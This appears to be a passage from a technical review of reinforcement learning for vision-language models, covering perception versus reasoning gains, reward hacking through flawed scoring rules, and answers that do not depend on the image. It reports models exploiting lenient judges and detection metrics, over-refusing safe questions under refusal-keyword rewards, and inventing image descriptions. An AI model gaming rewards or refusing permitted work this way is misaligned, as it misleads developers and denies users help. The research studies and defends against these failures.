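- **Image-text similarity:** CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, compares the transcript with the picture.
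- **Self-reward:** the model tries to solve the puzzle again from its transcript alone, without the image, and the transcript earns the success rate over one or four attempts.
- **Teacher model:** Gemini 3 Flash writes its own transcript, and a program compares the two.

The next table shows how strongly each one correlates with true perception accuracy, with the ordinary answer reward for comparison.

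| Reward | Qwen, coloring | InternVL, coloring | Qwen, Sudoku | InternVL, Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 0.348 | 0.407 | 0.419 | 0.425 |
| Image-text similarity | −0.001 | −0.001 | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Self-reward, one attempt | 0.320 | 0.373 | 0.466 | 0.457 |
| Self-reward, four attempts | 0.658 | 0.671 | 0.713 | 0.698 |
| Teacher model | 0.960 | 0.956 | 0.749 | 0.720 |

Image-text similarity is nearly useless here, presumably because one missing link barely changes how well a text fits a picture. Self-reward with one attempt is about as noisy as the answer reward, because a good transcript still leads to failure when the reasoning is wrong. Averaging four attempts removes much of that noise, which is the idea behind the Perception Success Rate of Xiong and colleagues. The teacher is almost perfect on graph coloring, but on Sudoku it is barely better than four attempts by the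 small model.

The correlations matched the training results, at least for Qwen on graph coloring. Training with the teacher's reward brought perception accuracy to 25.0% and final-answer accuracy to 21.0%, close to the results with true transcripts. With one-attempt self-reward, both were slightly lower than with answer-only training.

Wu and colleagues also tried a teacher's reward on ordinary visual questions, with a larger Qwen model judging whether each description was accurate and sufficient. Accuracy rose by 1.3 points on MathVerse (mathematics problems with diagrams) and 0.9 on MMMU-Pro (college-level questions), and stayed the same on HallusionBench, a test for visual errors. These gains are modest, and the benchmarks can't show whether they came from better perception. The diagnosis comes only from synthetic puzzles and two-billion-parameter models, and few everyday questions require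 a model to copy out every detail of an image without a mistake.

### Evidence from ordinary benchmarks

On more typical questions, people have to judge perception by reading the responses. In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and examined 200 of its errors on four mathematics and logic benchmarks. They attributed 67% to mistakes in perception, such as assigning the label *x* to the wrong side of a figure. The rest were errors of reasoning or arithmetic, or final answers that didn't match the steps before them. This led them to develop PAPO, a training method that encourages responses to depend on the image.

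A count like this describes the errors that remain after training. Perception might also have caused two-thirds of the errors before training, in which case perception and reasoning improved at a similar rate. Showing that one improved more than the other requires a comparison with the original model.

In *Perception-R1*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained each of two seven-billion-parameter models on geometry problems with an answer-only reward. Annotators checked each model's responses to the same 50 problems before and after training. A response failed on perception if it contained a visual error that mattered for the answer.

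| Model | Right answers | Correct perception | Right answers with wrong perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, before | 19 | 19 | 4 |
| Qwen2-VL, after | 28 | 23 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, before | 30 | 22 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, after | 38 | 24 | 15 |

After training, the newer model gave eight more right answers but read only two more images correctly. The share of its right answers that came with a misread image rose slightly, from 37% to 39%. In the older model, that share fell from 21% to 18%.

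After training, Qwen2-VL's perception improved on five problems and got worse on one, while Qwen2.5-VL's improved on four and got worse on two. Neither change was statistically significant under McNemar's test, which uses only the problems whose verdict changed (*p* = 0.22 and 0.69). But with only six such problems per model, all six would have had to improve for an improvement to be significant, so the test is too small to show that perception stayed the same.

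When the team trained Qwen2.5-VL with an added reward for accurate visual descriptions, perception improved on ten of the same problems and got worse on two (*p* = 0.04), a net gain of eight, compared with two for answer-only training. But the test compared this model with the untrained one, so it doesn't establish that the added reward improves perception more than answer-only training does.

### What black images measure

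Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, avoided judging written descriptions. They replaced images with black rectangles and defined three scores:

- **Vision:** the share of general visual questions that the model answers correctly with the image but not with a black one.
- **Vision-to-reasoning:** the share of visual mathematics questions that it answers correctly both with the image and with a black image plus a written description of the original.
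- **Reasoning:** accuracy on mathematics problems in plain text.

They applied these to three published training recipes, all based on Qwen models. Each recipe uses supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and the table shows scores before and after the reinforcement learning.

| Recipe | Vision | Vision-to-reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | 47 → 42 | 55 → 61 | 78 → 78 |
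| MMR1 | 44 → 50 | 46 → 54 | 60 → 62 |
| Revisual | 40 → 35 | 56 → 59 | 81 → 88 |

Vision-to-reasoning, the ability to connect vision with reasoning, rose in all three recipes. Vision itself fell in two and rose in one, and reasoning in plain text improved clearly only in Revisual. These results don't fit the simple view that reinforcement learning improves reasoning and leaves perception unchanged.

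But a model's vision score can fall without its perception getting worse. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly with the image, including 20% that it also answers correctly without it, so its vision score is 40. If it gets better at guessing and can answer 25% both ways, while still answering 60% with the image, the score drops to 35 even though its perception hasn't changed. The vision-to-reasoning score is similarly ambiguous, because better reasoning makes both of its conditions easier to meet.

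Li and colleagues trace the gains to the middle and later layers of the language model, where reasoning tokens attended more to the image after reinforcement learning. They also repeated the training with some layers frozen and concluded that changes to the later layers are necessary. Their results support this only weakly, because the reasoning score still rose from 26 to 34 with the late layers frozen, the same as in unrestricted training.

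### Evidence that perception improves

Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-CARE*, concluded, contrary to Wu and colleagues, that GRPO "mainly enhances perceptual abilities rather than reasoning". They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on first-person videos of everyday tasks. The model sees up to 16 frames plus the current view and picks the next action from several options. On new tasks in new surroundings, accuracy was 31.3% for the original model, 42.7% after supervised fine-tuning and 46.7% after GRPO.

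Chen and colleagues' evidence is a case study and attention maps. The fine-tuned model described a golf ball being hit from a tee, which hadn't happened. The GRPO model paid more attention to the ball and the other relevant objects, but its reasoning was poor. It suggested moving the ball to the tee, then chose the answer about hitting it. Their reading of these examples is plausible, but they didn't score perception separately, so the evidence is weaker than a transcript check.

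*RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning gives the vision encoder stronger representations than supervised fine-tuning does. According to Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, the method used was direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. The result may therefore not carry over to GRPO with an answer check.

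Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They used GRPO to train a three-billion-parameter Qwen model in four simple environments, including a grid with holes to avoid and a box-pushing puzzle, mainly rewarding success at the task. They then asked it plain visual questions, such as how many holes a picture contained. Accuracy on these questions rose by up to about 11 points, though the model had never been rewarded for answering them. Supervised fine-tuning on expert play did not improve accuracy.

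To find the source of the gain, they trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the answers from the model's internal activity. In the grid environment, probes on the vision encoder stayed between 66% and 69% accurate throughout training, while probes on a middle layer of the language model rose from 81% to 92%. The encoder's output apparently became no more informative, but the language model used it better. Artificially increasing the untrained model's attention to the image reproduced part of the gain.

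### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the teams define perception differently. Zhang and colleagues found no improvement in the information in the encoder's output, but a clear improvement in answering simple questions about a picture. Wu and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues score what the model writes, while Chen and colleagues look largely at attention, which can be on the right object even when the model misreads it.

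The studies also use different baselines. Chen and colleagues compare GRPO mainly with supervised fine-tuning, which produced invented events in their example, while Xiao and colleagues compare a model with its earlier version. GRPO could easily make a model's perception better than fine-tuning would, yet only slightly better than it was before training.

The task and the model should also make a difference, because the reward is most informative about whichever part fails more often. Suppose, as in the previous section, that a rollout has a sufficient perception with probability $q$, that its reasoning is sound with probability $\rho$, and that it earns reward only if both hold. If the two are independent, the reward's correlations with perception and reasoning are

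$$\sqrt{\frac{\rho(1-q)}{1-\rho q}}\quad\text{and}\quad\sqrt{\frac{q(1-\rho)}{1-\rho q}}$$

These are 0.50 for perception and 0.61 for reasoning on the hard-to-solve question from that section, and 0.87 and 0.25 on the hard-to-read question. Choosing the next action in a cluttered video may be closer to the hard-to-read case, which would help explain why training improved perception there.

But *Perception or Reasoning?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a broader comparison of four models on 17 benchmarks, found that reinforcement learning brought smaller gains where better perception would have fixed more errors. To estimate how many errors better perception would fix, the researchers gave each model an image description written by a stronger model. To estimate how many better reasoning would fix, they had a stronger model answer from the weaker model's own description. The balance varied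 even within one benchmark. On MME, a broad test of visual skills, two Qwen models had more to gain from reasoning, while Gemma 3 had more to gain from perception.

These results are compatible if models tend to repeat their misreadings. The correlations above depend on perception varying between rollouts of the same question. If a model misreads a small label every time, every rollout fails and the question gives GRPO no learning signal. Reasoning errors may vary more from one attempt to the next, which would give training more successes to reinforce. Researchers could test this by measuring how often a model's reading of the same image changes between rollouts.

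## Reward hacking through flaws in the scoring rule

In most of the training runs described so far, the answer checks worked. Reward hacking can also start with a flaw in the scoring rule, and several of the clearest cases come from developers who found such flaws in their own training runs.

### A judge that accepted vague answers

*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report by Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University on two multimodal models, describes pilot experiments in which a language model judged the answers. After more than 500 training iterations, the model being trained answered a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10" and a relativity problem that asked for a speed with "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Some judge models wrongly gave these answers high rewards.

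The two answers don't conflict with their answer keys, 7 and 99% of the speed of light, which is probably why the judges accepted them. A program that compares numbers would have rejected both. The developers' final system uses such a program for numerical answers in mathematics and charts, and relies on a judge model mainly where exact comparison fails. The scoring rule has to suit the task, because "43" and "43.0" are the same answer to a mathematics problem but different answers when the task is to copy text from an image.

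A weak verifier can also damage skills that it doesn't score. In one run, the verifier for science and mathematics was well tuned, but the verifiers for single-image and multi-image questions were poorly tuned. On single-image questions, the reward rose without any gain in accuracy. On multi-image questions, the model found shortcuts that repeatedly fooled the verifier. After step 150, the science and mathematics reward stopped growing, and scores on related benchmarks such as MathVista fell sharply. The developers blame the multi-image verifier, but the single-image verifier was also weak, so it's hard to be sure which one did the damage. The science and mathematics verifier was probably not the cause.

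### A detection metric that ignored false alarms

In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in a reward formula. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to detect objects. Each prompt named several categories, some of them absent from the image, and the model had to draw a labelled box around every object present. The reward was mean average precision (mAP), a standard metric that scores how well the boxes in each category match the true objects, then averages over the categories.

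The usual software for computing mAP leaves out any category that has no true objects. This does little harm on a large test set, where every category appears in some image. But the reward was computed on one image at a time, so boxes for absent categories didn't lower it. Suppose an image contains one dog and the prompt asks for dogs, cats and bicycles. A model that boxes only the dog gets the same reward as one that also adds boxes for a cat and a bicycle. When an image might contain a cat, adding a box for one can raise the reward but can't lower it. The trained model listed every category it could, and its responses became much longer.

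Shen and colleagues added a penalty for extra boxes:

$$R = \min\left(1,\ \frac{L_{\text{true}}}{L_{\text{predicted}}}\right)\cdot \text{mAP}$$

Here $L_{\text{true}}$ is the number of objects in the answer key and $L_{\text{predicted}}$ is the number of boxes in the response. A response with three boxes for one dog now earns a third of the reward. The table shows results on a subset of COCO, a standard collection of photographs, and the overall score on OVDEval, a harder detection benchmark.

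| Training | COCO mAP | COCO precision | COCO recall | OVDEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 56.1 | 33.8 | 25.5 |
| Plain mAP reward | 11.8 | 46.0 | 33.3 | 21.7 |
| mAP with the penalty | 21.1 | 67.3 | 43.8 | 31.0 |

Training with the plain reward left the model worse than it started, even on mAP itself. This is reward hacking in the strict sense, and it happened with a reward computed by a fixed formula from correct labels.

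The penalty only partly closes the gap, because it depends on how many boxes the model draws and not on which ones are wrong. If an image contains four dogs and the model finds only one, it can still add boxes for three nonexistent cats without being penalized. Models can exploit other box-scoring formulas too. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes models that shrink a box to a single pixel or expand it to cover the whole image, depending on which scores higher.

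### Image generators and over-stylized pictures

Models that generate images usually have no answer key, so developers train them on scores from other models. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a small generator, Janus-Pro-1B, with several such rewards. One run used HPS, a model that predicts which images people prefer. Another used an object detector to check whether the requested objects were present, and a third used a multimodal model to judge whether the image fit the prompt. A fourth run combined HPS with the detector.

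Each reward produced its own bias. HPS gave higher scores to vivid colors, and the generator trained on it made oversaturated, unrealistic pictures. Liu, He and Li (2026) call this failure over-stylization in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*. Training on either of the other two rewards alone produced simple scenes built around the requested objects, and these scored lower for appearance. Combining HPS with the detector made training more stable, but the pictures were still oversaturated.

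Some defects appeared under every reward, including duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible defects, and checked which image the reward models scored higher. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, barely better than chance. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. Training a generator on these scores therefore does little to discourage such defects.

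The team then instructed a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to look for defects, refining the instructions automatically on a small set of labelled images. The new scorer gave the clean image the higher score in 161 pairs. The next table shows how scores on WISE, an image-generation benchmark, changed when the team added this scorer to training.

| Training reward | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|
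| None | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| HPS and the defect scorer | 0.576 | 0.547 |

The defect scorer improved realism at some cost to aesthetics. But training on HPS alone also improved realism over the untrained model, so the flaws in HPS didn't cancel all the benefit of training, at least on this benchmark. The failure is milder than the one in *VLM-R1*, where training made the model worse overall.

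*Visual-ERM* (2026) describes similar problems in models that turn charts into code and tables into text. One common reward compares the model's output with a reference text, and another compares general features of the images rendered from them. Both can give near-perfect scores to output with visible errors. In training, both rewards rose quickly and then leveled off, which the paper interprets as a sign of reward hacking. A plateau is weak evidence by itself, since a reward also stops rising when a model has learned the task. The high-scoring outputs with errors are more convincing evidence, though the paper's own reward model identified those errors.

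### Scoring refusals instead of answers

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest controlled study. The team varied the reward, the model size and the training algorithm, mainly on safety questions about images, where the model should answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL models of 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters on example responses, then trained them with GRPO using eight rollouts per question.

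The first reward, R1, depends on the question's risk label and whether the response contains refusal phrases such as "I cannot". The second, R2, changes the refusal scores and adds a comparison between the response and a reference answer.

| Question | R1: refuse / answer | R2: refuse / answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 / −3.0 | +2.0 / −2.5 |
| Harmless | −1.5 / +1.5 | −1.5 / +1.0 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 / +0.5 | −0.2 / +0.5 |

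R2 halves these scores and adds $3\sqrt{c}$, where $c$ is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response. Both rewards subtract 0.01 per word, add 0.1 for responses longer than five words, and penalize repetition.

R1 favors refusal whenever the model is unsure. If a question has probability $p$ of being risky, refusing earns $3p - 1.5(1-p)$ on average and answering earns the negative of that. Refusing therefore earns more when $p$ exceeds one third. In the main training set, 234 of 649 questions were risky, or 36%, so a model that couldn't tell risky questions from safe ones would earn slightly more by refusing everything.

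R1 also does not measure an answer's content. On a harmless question, any six-word answer without a refusal phrase scores about 1.54, while a helpful 100-word answer scores about 0.6 because of the length penalty. R2 gives content more weight, adding 1.5 points to a response that contains a quarter of the reference's words.

Yao and colleagues call R1 "outcome-only", which is misleading because R1 never checks the final answer against a key. R2 is closer to an ordinary answer check, though it only counts matching words. The study's most striking figure, a 48.1% hacking rate, comes from the smallest model trained with R1 on data that included ambiguous questions. It does not measure how often ordinary answer checking leads to hacking.

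### How the study measures hacking

Judgments from a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, served as the ground truth for whether each response counted as hacking. The judge received the image, the question, the risk label and a reference response along with each response. Its instructions listed unnecessary refusals, generic answers and safe but unhelpful responses as hacking. The reward hacking rate (RHR) is the share of the trained model's responses that the judge classified as hacking.

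The newly rewarded failure rate (NRFR) is the same share among questions where the training reward went up:

$$\text{NRFR} = \Pr\big[\text{hacking}\ \big|\ r(y_{\text{trained}}) > r(y_{\text{start}})\big]$$

Here $r$ is the training reward, and $y_{\text{start}}$ is the fine-tuned model's response before reinforcement learning. Suppose the judge finds hacking responses to 40 of 100 questions, so the RHR is 40%. If the reward rose on 50 of the questions and 25 of those have hacking responses, the NRFR is 50%. Hacking is then more common on the questions where the reward rose than across all the questions.

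Yao and colleagues found that the NRFR was higher than the RHR for the smallest and largest models under both R1 and R2, and concluded that training created new failures. This doesn't quite follow, because the NRFR doesn't account for whether the starting model's response was also hacking. A response that was already generic before training and became shorter would count as a newly rewarded failure.

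Direct comparisons with the starting model, in which the judge also scored each pair of responses from 0 to 10, are better evidence. Under R1, the average score fell by 0.98 points for the smallest model and 0.64 for the largest, and 54.9% of the largest model's responses got worse. Training with R1 clearly did harm by the judge's standards, but these may be biased because the judge belongs to the same family as the trained models and the team didn't check its verdicts against human judgments on a large scale.

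### Results by model size and algorithm

The next table gives the hacking rates, in percent, on clearly risky or harmless questions. The last two columns compare the R2 models with their starting points.

| Parameters | RHR, R1 | RHR, R2 | R2 responses that got worse | Average change in score, R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6 | 25.5 | 40.0 | +0.21 |
| 4 billion | 33.2 | 16.6 | 35.3 | +0.48 |
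| 8 billion | 19.1 | 14.5 | 41.7 | +0.01 |
| 32 billion | 18.3 | 11.9 | 26.4 | +0.22 |

Larger models hacked less under both rewards, and R2 did better than R1 at every size. The test set has only 320 questions, so the difference at 8 billion parameters amounts to about 15 responses and could be due to chance. The differences for the two smaller models are much too large to be due to chance. R2 improved the average response, but a quarter or more of the responses still got worse.

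The source of R2's advantage is less certain, because R2 both changed the refusal scores and added the word check. On clear questions, the new refusal scores alone make little difference, since they favor refusal once $p$ exceeds about 36%, compared with 33% under R1. So the word check probably explains most of the improvement.

Adding ambiguous questions to the training and test data made hacking more common. For the smallest model, the rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1% under R1 and from 25.5% to 30.6% under R2. Some increase under R1 is unsurprising, because R1 rewards refusing an ambiguous question more than answering it, while the reference response answers and adds a safety note. But the increase was almost as large under R2, which rewards answering more, so the higher reward for refusal can't fully explain it.

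For the algorithm comparison, the team used a deliberately bad reward. It gave +5 for one exact refusal sentence, +1 for other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else, with a penalty for length. The highest-scoring policy under this reward is to answer every question with that refusal sentence.

GRPO had hacking rates of 48% to 53% across three model sizes. RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, had rates of 67% to 68%. DAPO's rate fell as model size increased, from 67.2% with 2 billion parameters to 48.5% with 4 billion and 45.5% with 8 billion.

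Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation weakens the effect of extreme rewards. If one of eight rollouts earns +5 and the rest earn −1, that rollout gets an advantage of about 2.6 under GRPO and 6 under RLOO. But DAPO normally divides by the standard deviation too, and the smallest model trained with it hacked the reward as much as the smallest one trained with RLOO.

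The experiment doesn't fully support the team's recommendation to use GRPO when a reward may be unreliable. RLOO reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest, so GRPO may just have learned the bad policy more slowly. It might also learn more slowly from a good reward, and longer training could bring its hacking rate closer to RLOO's.

On charts, the team also tried rewarding format alone. The reward grew 4.7-fold as the model learned the format, but accuracy grew only 1.1-fold, so the reward would have greatly overstated the model's progress.

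### Checking visual evidence by keyword

Yao and colleagues tested a natural remedy, a third reward (R3) that encourages the model to mention what is in the image. Another model listed the visible objects, people and actions in each training image, about 19 items on average. R3 keeps the terms of R2, adds points for words on this list, and subtracts points for content words found in neither the list nor the reference answer.

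This made hacking slightly more common at every model size:

| Parameters | R2 | R3 with keywords |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 11.9% | 14.1% |

A keyword check can't distinguish a correct description from a list of objects. If "knife" is on the list, "the woman is holding a knife" and "there is no knife" both earn credit for the word. The check can also penalize an accurate detail that the list omits. The increases are small, about 7 to 11 responses out of 320, and all four sizes share the same test questions. They are fairly good evidence that the keyword check didn't help, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

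On the chart task, Yao and colleagues replaced the keyword terms with a judgment from Qwen3-VL-235B, which received the image and classified the response's main claims as grounded in it, partly grounded or not grounded. The hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps when the verifier is reliable and hurts otherwise.

This is plausible, but the comparison changes the task as well as the verifier. Charts contain exact values and labels, while the safety questions require a decision about whether to answer. Even without visual evidence, the hacking rate on charts was less than half the smallest model's rate on the safety questions. Keywords might have worked on charts, or the model judge might have failed on the safety questions. Running each verifier on both tasks would separate the effect of the verifier from that of the task.

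Another weakness of the chart result is that the same model rewarded visual grounding during training and judged the final responses. The trained model may have learned to produce responses that this judge scores highly, including ones it consistently scores too highly. An independent judge or human ratings would show how much of the 1.5-point improvement is real.

### How developers try to prevent it

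The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a mixture of fixed rules and model judges for training on general image tasks. It presents the rules as a way to stop models from exploiting ambiguities in a learned reward. The rules protect against vague answers like those in the GLM experiments. But the detector in *VLM-R1* exploited a fixed rule, so rules also need to be tested against the strange outputs that training may produce.

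*Vero* (2026), an open recipe for training models on visual reasoning, uses separate scoring rules for different types of answer, such as numbers, boxes and clicks. It also lowers the format reward if a response to a short-answer question contains more than one boxed answer, which discourages hedging. A language model, Qwen3-32B, scores captions and other open-ended responses from 1 to 10. To reduce reward hacking, *Vero* instructs this judge to penalize responses that evaluate themselves or comment on their own writing. Because Qwen3-32B reads only text, it can compare a caption with a reference but can't check the caption against the image.

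Xiaomi's report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a more active defense. Before training, an AI agent searched the training environments for ways to cheat and the developers fixed what it found, repeating the process until the agent found no more exploits. During training, they audited responses and set the reward of any confirmed hack to zero before computing the advantages. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of responses throughout the final runs.

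Xiaomi's published examples all come from coding tasks, in which the agent copied an existing fix from the internet or a newer version of the software. A log of commands makes this kind of cheating fairly easy to confirm. An invented detail in an image description leaves no such record, so an auditor would have to check it against the picture. The 2% figure also excludes any hacks the audits missed.

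## Correct answers that do not depend on the image

In the cases above, a flawed scoring rule rewarded bad answers. A model can also earn reward through a visual shortcut, by answering correctly without using the visual evidence the question was meant to require. For example, a geometry problem may describe its whole diagram in the text, or a multiple-choice question may have only one plausible option. A stricter verifier wouldn't prevent this, because the answers are correct.

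People often describe such models as "not looking", which can mean three different things:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The model can answer without the image | Remove the image and ask the same question |
| The model ignores an image that it has | Change the image so that the right answer changes, and check whether the model's answer changes too |
| The model learned nothing from the images in training | Train a matching model without images, then test both with images |

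None of these implies the others. A model that could guess an answer without the diagram may still use the diagram when it has one, and a model that saw no images during reinforcement learning may still use them well afterward.

### Answering without the image

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested four leading models of late 2025, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, on six benchmarks with the images removed. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. They often described an invented image and reasoned from it instead of pointing out that the image was missing.

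Some of that accuracy is just guessing. On four-option questions, a model that scores 60% with images and guesses at random without them still keeps 42% of its accuracy. Ye and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the accuracy of random guessing, $c$, from both scores:

$$\frac{a_{\text{blind}}-c}{a_{\text{image}}-c}$$

Here $a_{\text{blind}}$ is the accuracy without the image, and $a_{\text{image}}$ is the accuracy with it. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on multiple-choice questions, before any further training.

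| Benchmark | With image | Without image | Random guessing | Share kept | Share kept, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 49.3% | 40.9% | 37.7% | 83% | 27% |
| MathVerse | 46.5% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 85% | 66% |
| MMStar | 55.4% | 26.1% | 26.9% | 47% | −3% |

After the correction, MathVerse is much easier than BLINK to answer from the text alone, although the two look equally easy before it. MMStar excludes questions that models could answer from the text, and on this test the filtering seems to have worked.

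The text can contain cues that people don't notice. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it outperformed every leading multimodal model they tested and beat radiologists by more than ten percent on average. The team used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, but the result suggests how much reward a model could earn by ignoring the image.

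Such cues are also hard to screen for. A common method is to tell a model that it has no image and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 scored lower under these instructions than when the team removed the image without mentioning it, so the method can miss questions that a model can answer from the text.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why ordinary training does little to discourage this. For a question $Q$, image $V$ and answer $A$, they compare the best possible model with the best one that ignores images. When training teaches a model to imitate given answers, the difference in loss is

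$$H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid Q,V)$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty. This is how much the image reduces uncertainty about the answer once the question is known. If the question nearly determines the answer, the difference is close to zero. Training on an answer check works in a similar way, since the incentive to use the image depends on how much more often looking succeeds than guessing.

That incentive varies widely. In the ten kinds of image questions that Ahmed and colleagues collected, images raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 points. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. This is a lenient count, because at least one of five independent random guesses on a four-option question would be right 76% of the time. The team also fine-tuned models to decline to answer when the image was blank or unrelated. This greatly reduced answers given without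 visual evidence, but it doesn't teach a model to use a valid image when it could guess instead.

A newer benchmark is much harder to answer without the images or videos. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had people write 522 open-ended questions about what an image or video implies, such as whether a car would fit between two others. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them, while people scored 93.1%.

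Without the media, the model passed 67 questions at least once but only four on all three attempts. This looks like guessing on questions with two possible answers. Flipping a coin three times for each of about 77 such questions would also produce around 67 with at least one pass, and around ten with three. When asked whether a seated musician could touch the conductor, the model answered that the conductor was too far away, which happened to be right. The test instructions told the model not to guess, so its 6.6% score may understate how well it could do without the media. Even so, the low score suggests that the way people write questions strongly affects how many a leading model can answer from text.

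### Ignoring an image that is there

A model's response to a question with an image doesn't show whether the model used the image, because it can invent a confident description. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore compares each response with the same model's response without the image. If the two match, the model may have ignored the image, but it may also have used the image and reached the same answer it would have guessed without it.

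Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Deltas*, applied this kind of test to models trained on final answers. They removed the images from mathematics benchmarks or replaced them with plain black or white ones. A model trained with GRPO lost almost no accuracy. One trained with DAPO, the variant that discards groups with identical rewards, did better without images, scoring 3.5% higher on MathVista. They conclude that training turned the models into "blind reasoners" that treat images as a distraction.

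If images don't raise accuracy, the model makes little use of them on that benchmark. But showing that training caused this requires a comparison with the original model, and other results suggest that this outcome isn't typical. Ye and colleagues found that the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 68.2% to 36.6% on MathVista without images. They also trained that model with GRPO on ViRL39K, the question collection Gao and colleagues used for mathematics. On held-out questions from the collection, the trained model scored 54.8% with images and at least 20 points lower without them. Their run lasted only 30 steps, while Gao and colleagues went through the data three times, so longer training might explain some of the difference between the two results.

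### A video model and shuffled frames

In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) tracked a possible shortcut as it developed while Qwen3-VL-8B was trained with GRPO on questions about videos. Xu tested the model at intervals on 640 five-option questions about the order or progress of events. The model answered each question twice, once with the video frames in order and once with them shuffled. The shuffling score is the share of questions on which both answers were the same.

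With an ordinary reward for correctness and format, the score stayed between 75% and 78% until about step 16. It then rose sharply until about step 24 and settled at around 91%. A second run with a different random seed followed nearly the same curve, so the jump is probably real.

Xu interprets the jump as a sign that the model stopped using the video, but the score only measures the effect of shuffling the frames. Shuffling removes only their order, and what remains may be enough to answer the question. If some frames show a child with a wrapped present and others show the child with a toy, the unwrapping clearly came in between. The score was already about 75% before the jump, so many of the questions may never have required frame order. The score could also rise because the model got better at such questions and gave the same right answer for the original and shuffled videos. Having people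 answer the questions from shuffled videos would show how many depend on the order.

Xu then added a penalty for correct answers that shuffling didn't change:

$$R = 0.9\,a+0.1\,f-\lambda h$$

Here $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and $f$ is 1 for correct formatting. $h$ is 1 if the answer is correct and the model gives the same answer to the shuffled video. $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The table shows results late in training. The last column is accuracy minus the column before it, which gives the share of answers that were correct and changed when the video was shuffled.

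| Penalty $\lambda$ | Shuffling score | Accuracy | Correct and unchanged | Correct and changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% | 78% | 4% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% | 47% | 14% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% | 38% | 17% |

Xu argues that most of the accuracy lost to the penalty had come from the shortcut, because the shuffling score fell more than accuracy did. A larger share of the correct answers became sensitive to frame order, but even with the strongest penalty, shuffling the frames left about 69% of correct answers unchanged.

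The penalty also rewards wrong answers more than correct ones when a question doesn't depend on frame order. With $\lambda = 1$, a correct, well-formatted answer that stays the same when the frames are shuffled gets a reward of 0.9 + 0.1 − 1 = 0, while a wrong, well-formatted answer gets 0.1.

GRPO magnifies the difference of 0.1 because it divides by the standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight rollouts give a correct answer that stays correct when the frames are shuffled, and the eighth gives a wrong one. The wrong answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each correct one gets −0.38. Some of the fall in accuracy from 82% to 61% may therefore come from training the model to avoid correct answers it could already give. Applying the penalty only to questions that require frame order would remove this incentive.

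Xu also tested whether the timing of the penalty matters. Starting from checkpoints of the ordinary run, Xu trained for 50 more steps with $\lambda = 1$:

| When the penalty began | Shuffling score |
|---|---|
| Before the jump | 60% by the end |
| During the jump | About 74–78% |
| After the jump | About 78–88% throughout |

Xu concludes that there is a critical window for intervening, before the shortcut is established. This conflicts with Xu's longer run at the same strength, where the penalty applied from the start but the score still climbed to about 89% before falling to 67%. An early penalty evidently doesn't always prevent the jump, and the score can fall late given enough steps. Each timing condition was also run only once, so the evidence for a critical window is much weaker than the evidence for the jump.

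### Training on gray canvases

To test whether a model learns from its training images, Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. Some copies trained with the real diagrams, while others got written captions, a plain gray canvas or no image instead. Each kind of training ran for 100 steps with three random seeds.

The team tested every model on 601 held-out problems, both with the real diagrams and without any image. The untrained model scored 17.5% with the diagrams and 6.8% without them. The table shows the average gains in points.

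| Training input | Gain, tested with diagrams | Share of the real-diagram gain | Gain, tested without images |
|---|---|---|---|
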